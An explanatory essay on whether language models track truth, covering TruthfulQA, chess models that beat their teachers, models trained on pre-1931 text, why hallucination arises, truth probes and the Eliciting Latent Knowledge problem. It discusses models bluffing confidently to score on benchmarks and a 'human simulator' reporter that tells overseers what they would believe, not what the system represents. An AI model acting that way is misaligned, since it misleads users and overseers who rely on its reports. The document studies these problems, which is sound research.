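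The largest GPT-3 answered 58% of questions truthfully when an instruction placed before the question encouraged truthfulness, and 12.5% when the instruction discouraged it. But even with the encouraging instruction, only 21.4% of its answers were both true and informative, so most of the gain came from declining to answer. One person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions truthfully.

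These scores come from models that had learned almost entirely by imitation, and later training soon changed the results. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, did better than GPT-3. So did WebGPT, which could search the web, and Gopher, a DeepMind model whose training text contained more scientific sources. Anthropic trained a model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers always came first. Without this fairly light adjustment the model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had, but with it the largest versions improved with size. By 2025 the test was no longer informative. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that the test's questions had entered models' training data and that some of its reference answers were wrong.

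The old results still matter to the sceptical argument because they come close to showing what imitation produces by itself. They fit the premise that the training objective does not depend on truth, but they are weaker evidence about what the model's internal states do. GPT-3 might have had no internal state that marked the mirror superstition as false, or it might have had one that had little effect on its answer when the surrounding text made folklore the likely continuation. Only tests inside the network can distinguish a state that tracks truth from one that tracks common opinion.

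### Quick answers as a vote

Owain Evans, who co-wrote the mirror question, has since suggested how models answer factual questions when they don't write out any reasoning first. He thinks the model usually combines the answers in many human texts instead of evaluating the evidence, and gives more weight to texts that fit the question and that resemble the sources behind answers which later training rewarded as truthful. Evans presents this as partly speculative, since nobody fully understands how models recall facts.

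A vote can be far more reliable than the voters. Suppose 101 sources each answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}p^k(1-p)^{101-k}.$$

The majority is right about 98% of the time when $p$ is 0.6, but only about 2% of the time when $p$ is 0.4. A model that followed the majority would therefore give excellent answers from mediocre sources on some questions and be wrong almost every time on others, depending on whether $p$ was above or below one half.

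This result depends heavily on the sources being independent, and web pages copy one another. If the 101 sources had copied in roughly equal shares from five originals, each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right only 68% of the time. If they had all copied one original, the majority would be right only as often as that original.

Giving some sources more weight can let the true answer win even when most sources are wrong. GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, which is a common but false belief. Suppose 70 casual posts repeat the belief and 10 medical pages deny it. The belief wins 70 to 10 if every source counts equally, but loses 80 to 70 if each medical page counts as eight posts.

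The source of those weights matters more to the question of a truth-seeking aim than the vote does. In a plain imitator, the weights depend on the kind of text the model is continuing, as with the atlases and travel posts, so the model tracks reliable writers only when the context calls for them. Training that rewards accurate answers can raise the weight of reliable sources in all contexts. The weighting would then have something like the function of tracking truth, even though the model had never examined a knuckle or read a clinical trial critically.

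Evans compares this with how people know things. Many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem, but very few have followed the proof. Still, someone who accepts the theorem on a mathematician's word has a settled view that she can carry from one conversation to another. If each question instead prompts a new vote, the result might change whenever the wording does. GPT-3's truthfulness scores changed little when Lin and colleagues paraphrased the questions, which is some evidence against such instability, although average scores can hide many reversals in individual answers.

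Evans also accepts that voting doesn't fully explain how models answer questions. Models can answer simple arithmetic questions that nobody has written down before, without showing any working, and in those cases there are no existing answers to count as votes.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Chess is a good test of the idea of a vote, because a player's results show how good the moves were, whatever anyone thinks of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human games from the website Lichess. The models received moves and results as text, with no board, rules or player ratings, and were trained only to predict the next character. Three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. When tested against the chess program Stockfish, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above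 anyone whose games they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. If the model gives move $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it plays that move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose 40% of players in some position find the good move, and 20% make each of three blunders. A perfect imitator of these players finds the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 57% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost every time near temperature 0. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, and the good move is more common than any single blunder, even though most players miss it.

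Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher at temperature 1, under the simplifying assumption that every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in any position. It reproduces the average of its teachers' behaviour, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's. The two successful chess models did best at a temperature of 0.001. In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature to that level raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions where the difference was larger, which makes sense because weak players may play sensibly for twenty moves and then lose the queen.

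The third model's failure supports the same explanation. Voting removes mistakes only if people make different ones. In positions common enough to compare, the players rated up to 1500 chose a narrower range of moves than the weaker groups did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The 1500-rated player lacks knowledge that most of his rivals also lack.

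Lin and colleagues had also run their models at temperature 0. That setting removed blunders from the chess games, but it did not remove the seven years of bad luck from the models' answers, because people who repeat the mirror superstition all name the same number of years, whereas chess players make many different bad moves. In the earlier example of ten passages about Australia's capital, a model that couldn't tell the passages apart would always answer "Canberra" at a temperature near 0. If four passages had said "Canberra" and six "Sydney", it would always answer "Sydney".

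So a system can be more reliable than any of its sources even if its training never rewarded reliability. Training rewarded the chess models for giving blunders the same probability as humans did, and the improvement came afterwards, from how the researchers picked the moves. The model doesn't need to represent one move as better than another for this to work, because a vote needs only the frequency of each move. A map of the activations in a model's last layer grouped positions partly by who was winning, but a map cannot show whether the model used that information to choose a move. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperature removes errors, and they say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

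### Models whose sources stop in 1913 or 1930

No weighting of sources will help if none of them contains the right answer. Researchers can create this situation by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. Other groups have trained models on text that ends at dates between 1875 and 1946, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained only on text from before 1918.

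The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked whether a second world war was coming, answered that this was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe and named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. For 2026, it described a Europe of a billion people, criss-crossed by railways, and steamships that take ten days between London and New York.

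Many well-read people in 1930 would have given a similar answer about war, and we would call them mistaken rather than dishonest. We can't tell from talkie's answer whether it is mistaken in the same way, because a model that represented war as unlikely and a model that only reproduced what people wrote about war in 1930 would produce the same words here.

Modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated documents can slip into a collection of old texts like the one used to train talkie. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had picked up details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. So talkie called a second world war unlikely even though it had absorbed some facts about that war. A person who did this would be either confused or lying. But talkie continues text to suit its context, so the more likely explanation is that its answer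 to a question about the prospects for peace draws on the many documents that discussed them in the 1920s, and the few stray pages about the war have almost no effect.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how well several of these models keep to their cut-off dates. They trained a model called TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, and collected 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025. They measured each model's surprise at an event as its loss, in bits per byte, on a sentence describing the event. Surprise rose around each model's cut-off date and stayed higher afterwards, while an ordinary modern model showed no such rise. A sentence about a computer company contains words and names that no writer used in 1913. Those alone would raise the loss, whether or not the model represented the event as false, so the rise should not be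 read as disbelief.

The researchers also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Even by a lenient standard, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cut-off. Luo and colleagues traced one such case, the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running publication that the library had dated by its first volume. The models also recalled earlier events poorly. Talkie could explain and correctly date 2.9% of pre-1931 events before its training for conversation and 34.5% after it. That training used historical reference books along with ratings and dialogue from a modern model, so it may have added some facts. But much of the gain probably came from facts the model had already stored and had not produced when asked. A wrong answer from a model trained only to imitate is therefore weak evidence that it has not stored the right one.

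A model trained on old sources can also go a little beyond them. Levine and colleagues gave talkie a few short programs in Python, a programming language created decades after talkie's cut-off, and a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward. When asked for the matching decoder, talkie wrote one by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This step is tiny, as were those in its other correct programs, but no text from before 1931 contained the answer, so a vote among old sources can't account for it.

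Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Success would strongly suggest that the model can follow evidence to a conclusion that nobody who recorded the evidence held. Most questions about the past can't be used this way, because evidence and opinion agree too closely to show which one the model is following.

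### Why rare facts invite invention

Talkie's steamships are out of date, but people did write about them, whereas the pond that ChatGPT supplied for John Major seems to have no source. Bang and colleagues mark this difference by reserving "hallucination" for answers that don't fit a model's training text or the user's input. In late 2024, a model whose training text ended in September 2023 might have answered that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That would have been false, but it matched the training text, so they don't count it as a hallucination. They do count an enthusiastic description of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist.

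Some theorists define hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 mathematical framework, a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it can produce statements absent from Wikipedia. On this definition, a model that faithfully repeated an error in Wikipedia would not be hallucinating.

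Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that good imitators will make things up even if the training text contains no errors. For their leading example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

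Their proof compares writing a correct answer with recognising one. Take a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, set at one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

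$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid answers}}{\text{number of errors}} \;-\; \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they appear in the training text.

An example with one birthday shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The model therefore sorts every statement as an error. It is right about the half of the test that consists of errors and wrong about the valid half, so its sorting error rate is one half. Doubling that gives 1, and subtracting 1/364 leaves about 99.7%, which is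 also how often the model will be wrong if it writes down a date at random.

A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe an easily built system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declines everything else. But it would imitate the training text poorly. If that text gives a date in 95% of the places where a birthday comes up, a model that always declines puts far too much probability on declining, and $\delta$ is about 0.95. Training would lower the loss by shifting probability back towards dates, which pushes the model to sound like the people who wrote about birthdays, most of whom knew the date.

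How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text leaves out, which we can estimate from the text itself using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If you have been catching butterflies and 20% of your specimens are the only ones of their species in your collection, the chance that your next catch will be a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text concern people whose birthday appears just once, about 20% of birthday questions drawn in the same way will concern people whose birthday never appears. An imitator trained on this text can only guess at those, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that it should get at least about 20% of the birthday questions wrong.

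The theorem uses facts seen once to gauge facts never seen. It doesn't imply that a model must forget whatever it has read only once. It assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so that knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help you predict the next. The exact bound subtracts a correction that shrinks as the collection grows, from about 12 percentage points with a million examples to about half a point with a billion.

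Some false answers have nothing to do with how rare a fact is. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so it doesn't handle the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained in step-by-step reasoning, spelled the word out and answered correctly. Step-by-step reasoning would not recover a birthday that was missing from the training text.

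### What calibration adds

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Imitation training tends to make language models calibrated too, because if a model gave its most likely answers too much probability, lowering those probabilities slightly would reduce the loss. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often its answers were right. OpenAI found that they matched less closely afterwards.

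An imitator's probabilities complicate the view that it is simply indifferent to truth. It can state a false birthday without any sign of doubt while spreading its probability thinly over hundreds of dates. For a famous birthday, such as Einstein's, it can put nearly all the probability on one date. So something in the network distinguishes dates it has learned from dates it is making up, even when the difference isn't visible in the finished sentence.

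However, the probabilities measure what text is likely to come next. They match the truth on exam questions because most of the answers people write to them are right. The probabilities also mix the two kinds of uncertainty that Yiu and colleagues describe, and a low probability may mean only that a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

Calibration still sharpens the question of honesty. A person who thinks there is a 1 in 365 chance that a friend's birthday is 3 July, but states it as fact, is bluffing. If a model's probabilities functioned as degrees of belief, its flat statement would be dishonest in much the same way. If they reflect only which words usually follow, the model has no private doubt to conceal and resembles the guest who repeats remarks about wine.

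### Exams that reward a guess

Later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, and often does. Kalai and colleagues think that the way developers test models works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model can never raise its score by declining, however uncertain it is. A guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth gave some, but might still have rated an honest refusal below a fluent answer with mistakes.

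"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares models to students who bluff in an exam. Suppose one model always signals its uncertainty correctly, and another is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. The second will rank higher on nearly every leaderboard. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing useful.

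Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and announce the charge in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, since a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For $t = 0.75$, the charge is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

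$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points for giving it. That is 0.6 points at a confidence of 90%, zero at exactly 75%, and a loss of 0.6 points at 60%. If the charge were only 2 points, answering would pay at any confidence above two-thirds, and the instruction to wait for 75% would be bad advice.

Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the rule in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. Stating the confidence threshold also lets evaluators check a model's behavior. If the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, a model that acts on its uncertainty should decline more questions and make fewer errors on the ones it answers. Developers can also add a comparable penalty to reinforcement learning, so that training rewards a model for declining.

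A model could do all this perfectly and still repeat common misconceptions. If it is 95% confident that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, it should say so under the rule. The rule encourages the model to match its assertions to its confidence, which is closer to honesty than to truthfulness. This works only if the model's uncertainty affects what it says.

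## A small model that learned to mark true statements

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could be tracking truth even if all it does is predict the next word. Their example is an investor who cares only about her return but still needs accurate beliefs about which firms will do well.

The argument shows only that tracking truth could help. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolutionary theorists have described cases where a creature does better by misjudging its potential gains, and others where learning about its surroundings isn't worth the effort. The same might be true of predicting text. To go beyond that possibility, someone has to find a feature of text that makes truth worth tracking, and then show that training on text with that feature produces a state that tracks truth.

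### Guessing what kind of author is writing

One possible explanation is that the model infers what kind of author wrote a text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting the next word can infer what the likely author believes and wants, and that these inferences shape what the model writes. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to truth. Some kinds of author are usually right across many subjects and share other features, such as a formal style. The paper's hypothesis is that a model groups these authors into a truthful persona and others into an untruthful one, infers from the context which persona fits, and continues the text accordingly. What it learns about an author from one subject would then carry over to others.

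Joshi and colleagues tested this by further training Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, an automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10%. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help a model answer questions about the climate, so they attribute the change to a persona the model already had. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no such gain.

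But "no" is often the right answer to a TruthfulQA question, as the paper acknowledges, so the model may have learned, in part, to say "no" more often. On 83 questions from another test, all about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a change well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

The stronger evidence comes from invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so combining 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true one and 1 under the false one. Every equation began with a label for its author. In one version of the data, some authors were mostly right about every operator and others were mostly wrong. When a new author was right about three operators, a model trained on this data gave true answers for that author on a fourth. In the other version, each author was right about a different handful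 of operators. A model trained on that data generalised erratically and gave false answers for the most truthful new author. The model could learn a general notion of a reliable author only if the data contained authors who were reliable across operators.

Probes also found both the true and the false answer in the model's activations just before it replied, whichever author the equation named. The model seems to have worked out both answers and picked the one that matched the author.

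The labels in this model's training text identified the writers but didn't indicate which ones were reliable. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a related experiment with two news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots. The training text also included unattributed examples that agreed more often with one source, and the models learned to give that source's answers. The rest of the text was the only available check on either source.

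### Whether false statements keep company

A model that sorts authors by style might never need to compare a statement with anything it has stored. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, therefore looked for a reason for a model to track truth even if every author wrote in the same style. Their "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that identifies the first claim as false can assign a higher probability to the second.

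For evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of documents that Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) had labelled event by event in *MAVEN-Fact*. They kept the 71,274 events with a definite label and found that 2.1% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, about 4.4 in every 10,000 pairs of events from the same article would contain two certain-false events. The actual figure was 9, about twice as many.

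This is much weaker support than it sounds. Li and colleagues asked their annotators whether the text presents an event as having happened, and told them to ignore outside knowledge. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but can't stop in time. The event "stop" is labelled certain-false because no stopping took place, yet the sentence may be true. So the clustering shows that mentions of things that didn't happen tend to appear together, as they might in an account of a failed rescue, but not whether false claims do. Ravfogel and colleagues call the documents news articles, but the original collection, *MAVEN* (2020), took them from English Wikipedia, which is unlikely to contain many runs of false claims.

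The hypothesis is still plausible. Anyone who has read a few pages each of a conspiracy site and an encyclopedia will have noticed something like the pattern it describes. But nobody has yet measured that pattern with this corpus.

### What the hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues then created synthetic data in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. "France Paris Italy Rome" is a true example. Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, the researchers draw each one at random from the full list of $A$ attributes, which might give "France Oslo Italy Lima". No label or change of style marks the false examples, so the only clue is whether the first attribute fits the first subject.

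Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes and now has to predict the fourth token. If it ignores the first statement, the best it can do when $A$ is large is to give the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the remaining $1-\rho$ evenly over the list. Measured in bits (using logarithms to base 2), its average loss is

$$L_{\text{ignore}} = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{A}.$$

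If it uses the first statement to work out which kind of example it is reading, it loses nothing on the true ones. On the false ones every attribute is equally likely, so it loses $\log_2 A$:

$$L_{\text{track}} = (1-\rho)\log_2 A.$$

When we subtract the second from the first, the terms containing $A$ cancel:

$$L_{\text{ignore}}-L_{\text{track}} = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho).$$

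The right-hand side is the binary entropy of $\rho$, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $\rho$. The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many attributes, because a random draw from a short list will sometimes pick the correct one.

At $\rho = 0.5$ the gain is 1 bit, the largest possible. A model that ignores the first statement gives the correct attribute half the probability it should in true examples, and gives every attribute half the probability it should in false ones, so its loss is 1 bit higher than necessary in both cases. At $\rho = 0.99$, ignoring the first statement adds about 0.01 bits of loss in a true example and 6.6 bits in a false one. False examples are so rare that the average gain from tracking is only about 0.08 bits.

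Tracking truth may help a model much less with real text. Even if we treat the certain-false labels as marking falsehoods, the rates in the Wikipedia articles imply that knowing one event's label gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about another's in the same article. The evidence can add up over the many statements in a long document, but tracking truth would still help much less with this corpus than with the invented data.

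### How the model compares a statement with its memory

To see how a network could get this reward, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one with a single layer that averages what the tokens so far contribute. In the simplest version, each token has its own slots in the list of numbers the network computes, so the researchers could see directly what training had done. By the time the network has processed two tokens, three things have happened.

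1. The subject retrieves its stored attribute. "France" adds to the slot that predicts "Paris", and it also subtracts from the slot for "France".
2. The attribute does the opposite. "Paris" subtracts from the slot that predicts "Paris" and adds to the slot for "France". In a true statement the contributions cancel. After "France Oslo" they don't, because "Oslo" subtracts from its own prediction and adds to the slot for "Norway", which leaves four stray entries.
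3. A normalisation step, which is standard in language models, rescales the whole list to a fixed length. The stray entries make the list longer, so everything else in it shrinks more.

Suppose each contribution has size 1, so averaging over two tokens reduces it to ½. The list also always holds two entries of size 1, one for the current token and one for its position. After "France Paris" only those two remain, and the length of the list is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. After "France Oslo" there are also four stray entries of size ½, which increase the length to $\sqrt{2+4\times\tfrac14} \approx 1.73$. Dividing by the length makes the position entry 0.71 after the true statement and 0.58 after the false one. A cut-off at 0.64 would therefore separate true statements from false ones, whatever country or city they mention.

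The network encodes truth linearly if a weighted sum of its activations, compared with a cut-off, separates true statements from false ones. No weighted sum can do this before normalisation. For example, "France Paris" and "Norway Oslo" are true, while "France Oslo" and "Norway Paris" are false. Both pairs contain the same four tokens, and up to this point the network has only added contributions together, so the activations for the true pair have the same total as those for the false pair. Any weighted sum therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so it can't put both true statements above a cut-off and both false ones below it.

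The network also uses the difference. When it reaches "Italy", the association stored for that word adds to the slot for "Rome". After a true first statement, the list contains little else, so rescaling makes "Rome" stand out and the network predicts it confidently. After a false one such as "France Oslo", the leftover prediction of "Paris" is as strong as "Rome", so the probabilities are more even. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a network with these stored patterns must behave this way. This state does well by the standard of use that Herrmann and Levinstein propose.

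### Memory first, then truth

Ravfogel and colleagues next let the network learn everything, including its embeddings and which earlier tokens to draw on. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, training went through two phases. In the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the network memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even when the first statement was false. A probe could separate true from false statements only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was abrupt. Around the same time, the network became less confident in its predictions after false statements. This order makes sense because the network has to memorise the correct attributes before it can detect statements that conflict with them.

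Small transformers with a more standard design went through the same two phases on English sentences about things like where people work. Making false examples rarer delayed the second phase, but it still occurred when only one example in a thousand was false. With no false examples, the network that learned everything itself never developed the marker. The formula predicts this, because $H_2(1)$ is zero.

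The simplest network, by contrast, came to separate true statements from false ones even when it had seen only true examples. Its attention was fixed, so it couldn't learn to ignore the first statement. The marker in this case is a by-product of how the network stores associations, since there were no false examples on which it could have improved the network's predictions. So finding a truth marker in a model isn't enough to show that training produced it because tracking truth was useful.

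### Signs of the same thing in larger models

Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, has many layers and learned from ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability it assigned to the right answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. A drop of that size would reduce a 60% probability to about 13%.

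A probe on the model's middle and later layers separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy. (Critics dispute what such probes detect in large models.) The researchers then subtracted the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones, and added three times the result to the activations in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences.

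These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't rule out another explanation. From two sentences that name the wrong language, the model may infer that the author is unreliable, or it may equally infer only that this particular list always names the wrong language. It could follow that narrower pattern without any general marker for truth.

Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, another openly available model, show how the signal develops in ordinary training. At step 3,000, the model completed 24% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the end of training, at step 143,000, these scores had risen to 88% and 0.83. Both scores rose together for much of that time instead of in separate phases. The separation in Pythia emerged gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that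 normalisation caused it. They offer their mechanism as one way a network can come to mark truth, and Pythia probably does it another way.

Progress isn't always steady either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of OLMo3 saved during training. OLMo3 is a recent model whose developers released its training data. The prompts began with obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges by what sounds true will get these wrong. OLMo3's performance repeatedly jumped and collapsed during training, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for limited space in the network, and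 that the latest batch of training text can determine which prevails.

### When most sources are wrong

In the four-token data, the "true" attribute is by definition the one that most often follows its subject, which can be the case even when most statements are false. If $\rho$ is 0.2, four examples in five are false, but the errors are spread across 512 attributes, like the blunders of the weak chess players. Each particular error therefore follows a given subject less than 0.2% of the time, compared with about 20% for the correct answer.

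The result would reverse if the errors were consistent. Suppose 80% of the training text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. The network would store Sydney as the capital, and its marker would label "Canberra" as false.

Experiments on mathematics support this. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave that solution and every error that could have been generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, though smaller models did not favor the correct solutions on the same problems. When the errors all followed one false rule, the 86-million-parameter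 model scored 49%.

The difference was larger when most solutions were wrong. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that copying the proportions would give. But when 80% of the solutions followed a single false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Another kind of single-rule error was not preferred over the correct solution, for reasons that remain unclear. These are tiny models that learned only mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

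The four-token network is a counterexample to the sceptic's claim that a state can have no function beyond what the objective directly rewards. Training rewarded only next-token prediction, yet it produced a state that indicates whether a statement fits what the network has stored and that affects the network's predictions.

A sceptic can answer that the state's function is to track common text, which happens to coincide with truth in this data. No experiment on the four-token network could decide between the two descriptions, because its world contains only the text. The man with the encyclopedia relied on his source just as completely, but he would also use his figure for the mountain's height when making plans and bets. The network's state only adjusts the network's confidence in the next word, so it has a truth-seeking aim, in the sense of function, only to a slight degree.

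The marker also helps the network predict false statements. After "France Oslo Italy", the network still stores the link between Italy and Rome, but it gives "Rome" a lower probability because the correct answer is unlikely to come next in an unreliable text. A good imitator of unreliable authors may therefore need to keep track of the truth.

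## Looking for truth inside trained language models

Even if a large model keeps track of what is true, as the four-token network did in a small way, someone still has to get that information out of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why asking the model might not work. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent the theft correctly while its owners, who see only the video, think the diamond is safe. So the owners add a "reporter", a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and train it to give the answers that people give after examining the evidence.

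Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the system's own information into English, while a human simulator predicts what a person looking at the evidence would conclude and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer to train on. If some of the training answers are wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it also predicts the mistakes.

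Imitation training makes this problem worse for language models because it rewards predicting what people would say. When a chatbot says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it may be reporting what it has stored about Australia or predicting what a knowledgeable person would write. The answer is the same either way, but only in the first case could it be an honest report of a belief about Australia.

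The Alignment Research Center, whose approach Christiano and his co-authors were presenting, later gave prizes for proposed solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that relies on the fact that a human simulator must contain a description of how people reason. Developers could therefore prefer reporters that don't help predict what people believe. But people are right about most everyday things, so an accurate reporter would also be somewhat useful for predicting their beliefs.

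### A search without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid the reporter. They trained a probe on a model's activations without labels for which statements were true, since a probe trained on people's labels might only learn to predict those labels. Instead, they used the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

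Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for each version. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", to stop the probe from simply reading the last word. The probe then gives each version a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the version is true. If $p^+$ is the number for "Yes" and $p^-$ the number for "No", training reduces

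$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \left[\min(p^+, p^-)\right]^2.$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term measures confidence and is zero only if one of the numbers is zero. For the question about cats, the loss works out as follows:

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
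|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe that gives "cats are mammals" a probability near 1 and its negation a probability near 0 has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. The method therefore sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy under whichever labelling of the groups scored higher, so it could never fall below 50%. The loss also penalises moderate probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4, however uncertain the model is, so the probe's outputs can't be read as degrees of belief.

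The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their tendency to favour one reply. A probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Many of the questions were about a passage given to the model, such as whether a film review was positive, and tested little knowledge of the world.

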